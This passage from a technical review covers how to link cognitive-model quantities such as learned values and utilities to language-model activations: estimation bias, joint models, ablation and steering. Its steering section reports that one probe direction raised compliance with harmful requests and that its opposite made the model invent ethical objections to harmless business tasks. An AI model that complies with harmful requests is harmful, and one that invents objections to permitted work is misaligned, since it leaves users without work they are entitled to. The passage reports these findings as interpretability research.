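Neuroscientists usually choose such signals from theory. Nunez, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, list candidates, such as the slope of a brain wave called the P300 as a signal of how fast evidence accumulates. An interpretability researcher rarely has a comparable reason to pick one activation out of thousands.

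### Cheaper ways to get the standard error right

Two-stage analysis has practical advantages worth keeping. *Leave-One-Trial-Out, LOTO, a general approach to link single-trial parameters of cognitive models* defends it as easy, fast and general, and notes that researchers don't have to choose a brain region in advance. An interpretability researcher searching 80 layers would want a quick second stage for the same reason.

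The simplest repair is to resample through both stages:

1. Draw whole runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Fit the cognitive model again to the choices in these runs.
3. Recompute the values and prediction errors with the new parameters.
4. Repeat the regression on the activations and record the slope.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the slopes across perhaps 1,000 repetitions. The researcher has to draw whole runs because a learned value depends on the order of the trials before it. In the earlier example with an estimated learning rate, this would give a standard error of about 0.17, compared with the 0.10 that ordinary software reports.

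Resampling corrects the width of the interval but not its centre. For utilities, it moves the centre further from the true slope, because resampling the comparisons adds more sampling error to each utility. At a reliability of 0.5, the original slope is half the true slope and the resampled slopes average about a third of the true slope.

Another option is to carry posterior draws, which psychometricians call plausible values, into the second stage. The researcher fits the cognitive model by Bayesian methods, draws K sets of parameters from the posterior, and runs the second stage once for each. The estimate is the average slope, and its variance is

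(average squared standard error) + (1 + 1/K) × (variance of the slopes between draws)

This works well for a learning rate. Drawing a learning rate that differs from the best estimate by Δ changes the slope by about −bcΔ, in the notation used earlier for generated regressors. The variance of the slope between draws therefore adds the term b²c²·var(α̂) that ordinary software omits.

The same procedure can make the error worse for utilities. A posterior draw equals the posterior mean plus random noise, and if the first stage ignored the activations, that noise is unrelated to them. The correlation with an activation is then multiplied by λ, the reliability, instead of by √λ as it would be with posterior means. At a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.57 with posterior means and 0.40 with draws. To avoid this, the model that produces the draws has to include the activation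 as a predictor of utility, which effectively makes it a joint model.

### Correcting the slope itself

If a regression has one inferred quantity, the researcher can divide the slope and its standard error by the measured reliability λ, and the correlation by √λ. The interval also needs to include the uncertainty in λ. For a probe trained on raw estimates, only the explained variance needs correcting.

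When a regression includes two inferred quantities, dividing each slope by its own reliability doesn't undo the mixing between them, so the researcher has to correct the covariance matrix before running the regression. In the earlier example, an activation followed x₁ with a slope of 1 and ignored x₂, but the fitted slopes were 0.39 and 0.37. The estimate of x₁ had a variance of 2, half of which was error. Replacing the 2 with 1 in the covariance matrix and solving the regression again gives slopes of 1 and 0.

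Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage Estimation of Latent Variable Regression Models*, trace a correction of this kind to work by Croon in 2002. They also describe a way to avoid the correction by using shrunken scores for the predictors and unshrunken scores for the outcome. In their simulations, this recovered the slope to within about 1% but overestimated the leftover variance by about a third. It also requires unbiased scores for the outcome, which typically don't exist when the raw data are yes-or-no responses, such as choices between two options.

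Their own method is more general. It treats the whole two-stage analysis as a black box and uses simulation to learn how far the box distorts a known slope:

1. Run the two-stage analysis on the real data and record the slope b̂.
2. Guess a true slope b₀.
3. Simulate a complete data set from the full model with that slope, using the first-stage parameters already estimated.
4. Run the same second stage on the simulated data.
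5. If the resulting slope is higher than b̂, lower the guess, and if it is lower, raise it.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat many times. In symbols, the k-th guess is

b_k = b_(k−1) − g_k·[b̂(simulated) − b̂]

where the step size g_k shrinks as k grows. In their studies it was 3k^(−0.6), which falls from 3 to about 0.05 over 1,000 rounds. The final estimate is a weighted average of the guesses in the second half. If the analysis halves every slope and the real data gave 0.3, the guesses settle around 0.6. A second set of simulations supplies the standard error, including the uncertainty from the first stage.

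Liu and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated data sets per condition. In the simplest study, one hidden quantity predicted another with a slope of 0.6, and each had five noisy indicators. The uncorrected slopes were 14–20% too low, while the corrected ones were within 2% of the true value. The corrected slopes also varied more. With 100 people, their standard error was 0.12, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 for the uncorrected slopes. A model that estimates everything at once also had a standard error of 0.12.

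Another of their studies is closer to the utility problem, because it measured each quantity with eight yes-or-no items. Four correlated quantities predicted a fifth, with true slopes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The uncorrected analysis underestimated the largest slope by more than a quarter and overestimated the smallest by 8–10%. After correction, all four estimates were within 3% of the true values.

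| Method | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling through both stages | Standard errors that are too small | Attenuation |
| Posterior draws made without the activations | Standard errors for learned values | Attenuation, which it worsens for correlations with utilities |
| Reliability or covariance correction | Attenuation and mixing between regressors | Uncertainty in the reliability, unless added |
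| Bias correction by simulation | Attenuation, mixing and standard errors | A wrong model |
| Joint model | Attenuation, mixing and standard errors | A wrong model |

None of the methods in the table deals with misspecification. This is clearest in the simulation method, because step 3 needs a program that generates choices and activations. If the network forgets and the program doesn't, the method will accurately remove a distortion that the real data never had. Researchers also can't use any of these methods to determine whether a signal follows value or one of its rivals.

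### When the activations outvote the choices

The tutorial chapter *Joint Models* describes a third type, called integrative, in which a single process generates all the data. For learned values this is perhaps the most natural choice. One learning rate α produces the values V, and the values drive both the choices and an activation s:

LL = Σ log P(choice(t) | α, β) + Σ log Normal(s(t) | bV(t), σ²)

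The joint fit also uses the activations to estimate the learning rate α. This helps when the model is right, because activations can constrain α much more tightly than choices can, but the same tight constraint becomes a problem when the model is wrong.

Suppose the choices alone give a learning rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05. The activation follows some related quantity that forgets old rewards faster, and on its own it gives 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01. The joint estimate weights each by one over its squared standard error, 400 against 10,000:

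(400 × 0.20 + 10,000 × 0.50) / 10,400 = 0.49

Its standard error is 0.01. The researcher sees a precise learning rate that the behaviour contradicts by almost six standard errors.

Activations could easily dominate in this way. With 6,000 trials and a signal about as strong as the best feature that Demircan and colleagues found, using a learning rate of 0.5 when the true rate is 0.1 lowers the log likelihood of that one feature by 216 units. In their study, Q-learning fit behaviour better than the reward-only model by only 135 units in total. In an example in *Joint Models*, brain scans dominate because their likelihood is much larger, so changes to the behavioural part hardly affect the total. The chapter recommends fitting each part separately before sampling them together, and sampling for longer. These steps help the software find good values but don't change the weight of each kind of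 data in the final answer.

A researcher can instead cut the feedback. The full posterior for the learning rate and the neural slope is

p(α | choices, activations) × p(b | α, activations)

and the cut version replaces the first factor:

p(α | choices) × p(b | α, activations)

This means drawing the learning rate α from a fit to the choices alone, estimating b given that draw, and repeating. The activations can no longer affect the estimate of α, so a mismatch shows up as a poor fit to the activations. In the example, α stays at 0.20.

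Cutting the feedback is the same procedure as carrying posterior draws into the second stage, and it has the same drawback. The drawback is minor for a learning rate, but for utilities the attenuation returns, because the joint model removes it by using the activations to help estimate each utility. A researcher therefore can't use this method to fully protect the utilities from a wrong neural model and also remove the attenuation.

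It makes sense to fit the choices and the activations separately before fitting them together. Combining them makes the estimates of the shared parameters more precise if the separate fits agree, but would hide any disagreement, which is itself a finding about the model.

### When the probe defines the utility

Directed models run into a different difficulty when s(t) is a whole layer instead of one chosen signal. Let the difference in value be a weighted sum of activations, w·a(t), and estimate the weights w from the choices:

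P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·a(t)))

At the last layer, a language model computes the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum of its (rescaled) activations, and the difference between the scores for A and B determines the relative probability of choosing A. With enough data, the fitted w·a(t) will reproduce that difference. The fit will be excellent, but the researcher will have mistaken the network's policy for value, because the likelihood doesn't require w·a(t) to follow past rewards or to change by a prediction error.

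A good fit is even weaker evidence when there is too little data. The two-step game had 6,000 choices, and a weighted sum of 8,192 activations can match any 6,000 choices perfectly, even coin flips, as long as no trial's activations are a weighted sum of other trials' activations.

The probes of Mazeika and colleagues seem to be a directed model of this kind. They trained them "using the same preference data as before", which suggests that they trained the probes through the choice likelihood, without first fitting a utility to each outcome. One figure caption, which describes probes "trained to predict Thurstonian utilities", would also fit ordinary two-stage training. If they did use the likelihood, the probe sets μ(x) = w·a(x), and training maximises

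Σ log Φ[(w·a(x) − w·a(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

over all recorded choices of an outcome x over an outcome y, with a second set of weights for the variances.

Training this way avoids a noisy target, and an outcome with five comparisons automatically counts for less than one with fifty. An outcome that won every comparison would have no finite utility if fitted alone, but the shared weights, with a penalty, keep its score moderate.

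What it loses is an independent definition of utility. A fuller joint model would write

u(x) = w·a(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is the part of the utility that the weighted sum misses. The choice-trained probe sets e(x) to zero for every outcome, so utility becomes whatever weighted sum of activations best predicts choice. Mazeika and colleagues partly make up for this by comparing the probe with utilities fitted without activations, and the gap in accuracy closes as networks grow.

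How much this means depends on whether the test used new outcomes or only new pairs of familiar ones. There are only 500 outcomes, and a layer of a large network has thousands of activations, so a lightly penalised probe could assign the outcomes any utilities. If the test used new pairs of familiar outcomes, such a probe would match the freely fitted utilities whatever the activations represented. Accuracy rises with depth, which counts against this explanation, because the layers all have the same width and would be equally good at memorising. The probe also can't copy the network's answer from the last layer, because it reads each outcome on its own, before the network has a choice to make.

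Gilg and colleagues made the opposite trade-off. Their utilities are noisier targets but come from choices alone. It should be possible to get most of both advantages by training a probe through the choice likelihood, then testing it on new outcomes against utilities fitted to separate choices.

### Joint models of language models so far

Apart from probes trained on choices, there appears to be no published joint model of a neural network's behaviour and activations. The closest work, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models only behaviour. It uses Bayesian methods to fit two groups of parameters to a language model's choices. One group describes the model's preferences, and the other describes how it turns them into actions, including its precision, its bias towards repetition, how far ahead it plans and how often it lapses.

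The two groups can compensate for each other, since the same choices might come from a weak preference or from a strong preference with frequent lapses. Fitting them together includes that ambiguity in the uncertainty about the preferences. It also addresses some of the misspecification in two-stage studies, such as leaving out a habit of repeating choices. A second stage could also use the posterior draws of the preference parameters directly, though the warning about attenuation above still applies.

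Sun and colleagues use activations to improve a cognitive model, but they don't fit behaviour and activations through a shared likelihood. An AI agent proposes strategies that an existing model lacks, based on the behaviour, the model's fit and the internal signatures. Another agent turns the proposals into code. The activations therefore influence which equations the researchers try, but the researchers choose between those equations using the ordinary fit to behaviour.

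A first joint model of a language model's choices and activations could be small, with one learning rate and one feature selected using other runs. Before fitting the choices and the feature together, researchers would need to check that fitting each separately gives the same learning rate.

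## What can experiments on a network test that a correlation cannot?

Researchers can run a network twice on the same text, change one word of that text, or change one activation while keeping the text the same. Neuroscientists can't do any of this precisely with a person. The table lists four options that don't require changing activations, and each removes a different error from a two-stage analysis.

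| What a researcher can do | Error it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the probability of each choice from the output | Sampling noise in fitted parameters and utilities | Whether the cognitive model has the right form |
| Replay a history with one reward changed | Confusion with position and other trends in the text | Whether the network uses the signal it carries |
| Draw rewards at random, independently of time | Chance matches between drifting series | Whether the signal is value or just recent reward |
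| Run the analysis on an agent with a known algorithm | Wrong parameters and a wrong cognitive model | Whether the network uses the same algorithm |

### Reading probabilities instead of choices

The difference between a language model's scores for the tokens A and B is the log-odds of choosing A. Under the softmax rule,

log[P(A)/P(B)] = β(V_A − V_B)

One pass through the network therefore gives the exact log-odds of a choice, which sampling can only estimate. With 100 sampled comparisons, the estimate of a utility difference of about 1 had a standard error of 0.23. Reading the log-odds directly reduces that error to zero for the prompt used.

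It also makes learning rates much easier to estimate. In the earlier example, the agent picked A four times and received rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. Its choices couldn't separate a fast learner (α = 0.5, β = 3) from a slow one with more sensitive choices (α = 0.1, β = 12). But the log-odds are βα before the second choice and βα(2 − α) before the third, so their ratio is 2 − α. The fast learner has log-odds of 1.5 and 2.25, a ratio of 1.5, and the slow learner has 1.2 and 2.28, a ratio of 1.9. These two log-odds are enough to find both parameters, and the log-odds before the fourth choice then test the model. They should be 1.13 for the fast learner and 2.05 for the slow one. Since there is no sampling noise, a mismatch would mean the model is wrong.

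Reading the log-odds directly would also have helped Wang and colleagues, whose estimates of β nearly all reached the cap they had set. Because the estimates hardly varied, their reliability across models and sampling settings was close to zero. A network that picks an option 99.9% of the time and one that picks it 99.999% of the time will usually make the same choices over 100 trials, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5.

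With this method, a researcher still has to average over several versions of the prompt, because the log-odds depend on its wording and the order of the options. The method is also unreliable for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. That reasoning has often determined the answer by the time the model names it, so the probability at that last step is a poor estimate of how often the model would choose A overall. The researcher then has to sample many complete answers.

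### Replaying and randomising a history

Suppose a researcher takes a transcript in which the agent always picks the same option, changes one reward from 0 to 1, and runs the network on both versions. The number of trials, the choices and the length of the text stay the same. If the changed reward came j trials ago, the learned value should rise by

α(1 − α)^(j−1)

With α = 0.1, that is 0.1 for the latest reward and 0.066 for the fifth-latest. A feature that counts episodes won't respond, and one that copies the latest reward will respond only when j = 1. By changing one reward at a time, the researcher can trace the whole curve for a feature and again for the choice log-odds. If the two curves fade at different rates, the feature and the behaviour don't follow the same learned value. (This test means more for single features and for choices than for probes, which can add up the rewards themselves.)

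Randomised rewards allow an exact test against drift. The researcher fixes the sequence of choices, draws the rewards at random and shows the network the resulting transcript. The researcher then draws, say, 999 other reward sequences in the same way, without showing them to the network, and computes the value series for each of the 1,000 sequences. If the activations don't depend on the rewards, the series from the rewards shown is no more likely than any other to match the activations best. The p-value is its rank, counting from the best match, divided by 1,000, and it is valid however slowly the activations drift. A feature that follows only recent rewards would still pass the test.

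One drawback of both methods is that they give the network transcripts containing choices it might not have made. Researchers would need to check that its choice probabilities on these transcripts resemble those in ordinary play.

### The grid world with known values

Demircan and colleagues came closest to an analysis with a known algorithm in their grid-world task. They trained 50 Q-learning programs to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5 × 5 grid. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and −1 for every other step. The programs made some random moves in the first 15 episodes, then always took the action with the highest value. Llama read the moves and rewards as text and predicted each next move. The researchers took its predictions from the scores for the four directions, without sampling.

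The researchers knew the learning rate (0.1), the discount (0.99) and the form of the model because they had written the programs. Nothing in the target series was estimated, so estimation error could not attenuate the correlations, and the model of the agent was not misspecified. They found features whose correlation with the prediction error was at least 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the best feature in the two-step game. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the longer averaging in the grid world makes chance matches more likely.

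Llama could have predicted the moves just by copying earlier ones. To test this, the researchers kept the moves and replaced each reward with a random +1 or −1. Llama then predicted the same moves less accurately, so it had made some use of the rewards. This fits the earlier finding that the features matched values computed from the true rewards better than values computed from random ones.

Two other controls make the case for reinforcement learning less clear. Removing the rewards made Llama's predictions worse, but only after the programs had finished exploring. Swapping the rewards' plus and minus signs had a smaller effect. If Llama had learned values from the swapped rewards and predicted the most valuable move, it should have expected the program to avoid the goal and done worse than with no rewards. It probably relied a good deal on earlier moves, which were still in the text.

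The known values also belong to the program that produced the moves, and Llama may predict those moves in a different way. The task shows that Llama's activations contain information closely related to Q-learning's variables when the text comes from a Q-learner, and it rules out errors in the first stage as an explanation, but it can't show that Llama runs Q-learning.

Researchers could use the same transcripts to measure how much error the first stage adds. They would estimate the learning rate from the program's moves, as if it were unknown, and search Llama's activations for the resulting series. Comparing how well the activations match this series and the true one would extend parameter recovery to the whole analysis. Researchers could also repeat the analysis with text from the agent that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein built, which learns a policy and has no values. If the analysis found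 equally strong "value" features there, we should trust it less elsewhere.

It is harder to obtain a network whose own algorithm is known. Training a network to imitate a Q-learner's choices determines what it chooses but not how it computes those choices. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to establish the algorithm.

### Switching features off

Researchers mainly intervene by ablating a feature (setting it to zero), clamping it at a chosen value, or steering the network by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations.

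Demircan and colleagues ablated the feature in layer 34 that best matched the prediction error. Before each choice, they replaced Llama's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction with this feature set to zero. Llama then earned significantly fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. Clamping the feature at −10 substantially weakened the correlations of later features with Q-values and prediction errors. In the grid world, ablating four such features in four different layers made Llama's predictions significantly worse. On the graph without rewards, ablating one feature in layer 64 lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

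For comparison, the researchers ablated the feature in the same layer with the lowest correlation with the prediction error. In the two-step game this didn't make Llama's choices less consistent with Q-learning, and in the grid world it hardly affected the predictions. This shows that not every ablation does the damage. But the control is weak, because ablating it may change the activations much less. Ablation changes the activations by the feature's value times its direction, so if the best-matching feature is usually at 5 and the control at 0.1, and their directions have equal length, the first ablation changes the activations 50 times as much. The control may also have nothing to do with the game. Ablating a feature that does, such as one for the current state or the latest reward, might have done as much damage as ablating the supposed error signal.

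A stronger control would match the size of the change and include features that track rival quantities, such as reward and episode number. Only a few dozen features vary in each layer, so the researchers could ablate each one separately. If there were 40 and ablating the prediction-error feature did the most damage, the probability of that by chance would be 1/40, or 0.025.

The meaning of a zero value for this feature is also unclear. The autoencoders can't produce negative feature values, but prediction errors can be negative. Either the feature is zero for all negative errors, or some positive value represents "no error". In the second case, setting the feature to zero imposes a strongly negative error signal instead of removing the signal. The clamp at −10 goes further, to a value the feature never takes by itself.

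The outcome measure, points earned, is also too general to identify what the ablation removed. An agent that loses its prediction errors should keep its current preferences and stop updating them, while one that loses its values should choose at random. Both would earn fewer points, and so would an agent that could no longer read the prompt properly. A more informative experiment would ablate the feature only after the payoffs had changed and check whether Llama's old preferences stayed the same.

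General damage to the network most likely explains the strongest result from Pan and colleagues. Ablating the uncertainty feature in Llama 3.1 70B made most moves invalid, leaving too few valid ones to estimate how much uncertainty influenced the choices. Pan and colleagues conclude that the feature plays a fundamental role in understanding the task and its history. But the feature is in layer 2, so errors introduced by ablating it pass through almost the whole network.

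Ablating the empowerment feature gave a more specific result, because it reduced the weight of empowerment in Llama's choices. That weight was already close to zero, however, so there was little to remove. In the 8-billion-parameter model, ablating the uncertainty feature substantially reduced the weight of uncertainty and left enough valid trials to measure it, though performance also declined markedly. Ablating the empowerment feature had very little effect in this model.

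*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interprets this kind of damage more cautiously. Skipping one component of one layer changed up to 29.2% of a language model's actions, but the skip had no intended target, so the paper treats it as a control for disruption. A readout from the activations at the same site predicted how undecided the model was (rank correlation 0.77), but none of the interventions there reliably controlled the action.

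An ablation that doesn't change behaviour is as hard to interpret as one that damages it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so another pathway can compensate. In the graph task, for example, features matching the prediction error reappeared soon after the ablated layer.

### Steering a choice

Gilg and colleagues achieved much finer control. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the probe's direction to the activations on one task's text and subtracted it on the other's. When they raised the steering strength from −0.06 to +0.06 of the activations' average length, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The steering worked on pairs with one harmful and one harmless task, and the same direction steered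 all six of the other personas they tested. They chose the final range after looking at the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but that choice can't explain an effect this large.

It does not follow that the direction represents utility. To a first approximation, adding c·d to the activations changes the choice log-odds by

c(g·d)

where g is the gradient, the list of how strongly the log-odds respond to each activation. Any direction d gives some control unless g·d is zero. It might represent utility, whether the task is acceptable, how much attention the task attracts, or simply an instruction to choose it.

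The random direction does little to distinguish these possibilities. Gemma has 5,376 activations per layer, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√5,376, or 0.014, with the gradient. A small push along it therefore typically has about 1% of the largest effect that a push of that length could have. A better control would be a direction for some other meaningful property of a task.

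Other results from the same study suggest that the direction has a broad role. At c = 0.05, steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. At c = −0.05, steering made Gemma invent ethical problems in 49% of harmless business scenarios, compared with 2% when the researchers steered an unrelated part of the same text. A direction that represents "this is acceptable" could explain both results and the choices between tasks.

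Steering one task at a time also had asymmetric effects. When both tasks were harmless, strong enough negative steering could prevent Gemma from choosing the steered task, but positive steering hardly raised the probability of choosing it above one half. A shift in utility should move the log-odds equally far in both directions. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma's utilities for most harmless tasks are already so high that there is little room to raise them.

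Removing the direction altogether left Gemma's choice unchanged on 98–99% of pairs, even at layer 23. So the direction can control choices, but it isn't necessary for them. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same, even though a random direction accounts on average for only 0.02% of the activations' squared length. That makes the comparison hard to interpret.

In a further experiment, the researchers copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one prompt into another that listed the same two tasks in reverse order. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. In a part of the experiment that also tested unrelated tasks, copying reversed the choice in about 84% of cases when the two prompts contained the same tasks, and in about 31% when the second prompt contained two unrelated ones. Part of what the activations carried must therefore have been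 a decision about position, "choose the second one", rather than a utility.

### Decoding well and steering badly

Researchers may be unable to control behaviour using a quantity that a probe can read easily. In a small pilot on Qwen with ten pairs of tasks, Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted utilities slightly better than it did on Gemma (r = 0.95 versus 0.87 at the layers they steered). But steering changed the probability of choosing the steered task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. They suggest that Qwen may be harder to steer because its architecture sends each token through only some of its components.

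*Representation Without Control* (2026) steered Gemma along a direction that separates realised gains and losses from unrealised ones. If this distinction drove risk-taking, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects, but it didn't. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) steered a language model along a direction from pain to pleasure and measured the change in the log-odds. Steering strengths between −2 and 2 on the paper's scale produced almost no change, and the modest effects it found came from larger strengths, up to 200.

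An effect that requires a very large change to the activations is a warning sign, because the network may never produce such activations itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave two language models prompts with scrambled examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish, and then added a steering vector that restored the correct answers. The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between scrambled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Shortening them to the natural length removed almost all of the effect.

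They also compared each task's steering vector with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, only the task's own vector worked well. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 is the effect of copying in the correct activations at all later layers. A random direction scored only 0.18, but three other directions scored 0.61 to 0.67: the natural difference between the correct and scrambled versions of the same prompt, an average of such differences over other prompts, and the steering vector for a different task. A researcher who had tested only the random direction would have concluded that the effect was specific to the task's own vector.

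### Predicting the size of an effect

A cognitive model makes a much more precise prediction than "behaviour will change". Suppose the learning rate is α = 0.1 and the sensitivity is β = 2.5. If a feature really carries the prediction error, raising that error by 1 should raise the value of the chosen option by α × 1 = 0.1, and the log-odds of choosing it again by

βα = 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

If the two options had been equally likely, the probability of the chosen one should rise from 0.50 to 0.56. The value of the other option shouldn't change.

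The sign of the effect therefore depends on the previous choice, which distinguishes an error signal from a simple push towards one answer. The table shows the expected change in the log-odds of choosing A next.

| What the edited signal represents | Agent had chosen A | Agent had chosen B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Reward just received | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| A tendency to choose A | Positive | Positive |
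| Approval of both options equally | 0 | 0 |

The difference should also be multiplied by 1 − α each time the agent picks the option again, so after ten more picks it should be 0.09.

Raising the reward r by 1 also raises the prediction error δ = r − V by 1, so this edit can't distinguish a reward feature from a prediction-error feature. The researcher can separate them with a second edit that raises the expected value V just before the outcome. A prediction-error feature should then fall by the same amount, while a reward feature should not change.

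Features aren't measured in units of reward, so the researcher must first find what size of edit corresponds to an error of 1. One way is to replay a history with the last reward raised by 1 and measure how much the feature changes. The researcher then restores the original text and makes the same change to the feature alone. This keeps the edit to a size that occurs naturally and provides a benchmark, because the changed text should move the log-odds by 0.25. If editing the feature moves them by only 0.05, either the feature carries at most a fifth of the effect or later layers have recomputed the error from the reward still in the text.

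An effect of 0.25 on the log-odds is small, raising a probability of 0.50 only to 0.56. Sampling would take about 1,000 choices in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. Reading the probabilities directly shows the change in log-odds with a single pair of runs, and the remaining runs can test whether it holds for other histories.

A similar test would work for utilities. If β = 1 and an edit raises a task's utility by one unit, the log-odds of choosing it over any alternative should rise by one. The edited task should also win as often as an unedited task that already had the higher utility. By this standard, even a swing in probability from 0.01 to 0.99 is uninformative, because no theory predicted its size.

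### Tests of this kind since 2025

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along a direction for incentives in simple games and measured how the preference between two actions changed with the strength of the steering. The effects were weak and selective. In some games the models already favoured one action with a probability of up to 0.97, which left little room for an increase. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) refitted a model of risky choice after steering towards fear, to see how parameters such as loss aversion changed. Changes in these parameters are more informative than changes in the choices alone, but the study didn't test a prediction about how the parameters would change.

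Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did fit an equation that predicts how much steering will change behaviour. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of someone answering questions in character, for instance as a narcissist, while steering it towards or away from the same character. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. In their model, the log-odds of an answer in character are

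a·m + b + γN^(1−κ)

where m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and κ are fitted constants. (They write α for κ, which is not a learning rate.) Steering and examples therefore simply add up. Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5. Without steering, the character takes over after 36 examples, because √36 = 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds brings this down to 16.

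The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, and 0.97 with the number of examples needed for the switch. The relationship broke down when the steering became too strong. These results are good evidence that moderate steering has regular effects on the log-odds, but they don't show what the direction represents. The researchers estimated the parameter *a* from the effects of steering, and any direction that shifts the output by a constant amount would fit the same equation.

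The register experiment by Shih and colleagues comes closest to the sharper test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activations for that bit without changing the written text. Since they knew the rule for each move, they knew what the next state should be if the model was using the edited bit.

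In two versions of the task, the next hidden bit followed the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits that changed the same number of dimensions. When the edit stayed the same but the next move changed, the answer changed as the rule required, which couldn't happen if the edit simply pushed towards one answer. A similar experiment on Mistral-7B gave 93% and 94%.

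In one version of the task, an ordinary steering vector also produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, but only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activations that stored the bit. The two interventions would have looked fairly similar if judged only by the answers.

The model in this experiment had learned to write its state down explicitly, which makes the state much easier to find than a value that a network might compute on its own. No published study appears to have run the equivalent test on a learned value or a prediction error. In such a test, with a learning rate of 0.1, a researcher who sets the value V to 0.8 should find that it becomes 0.82 after a reward of 1 and 0.72 after a reward of 0.
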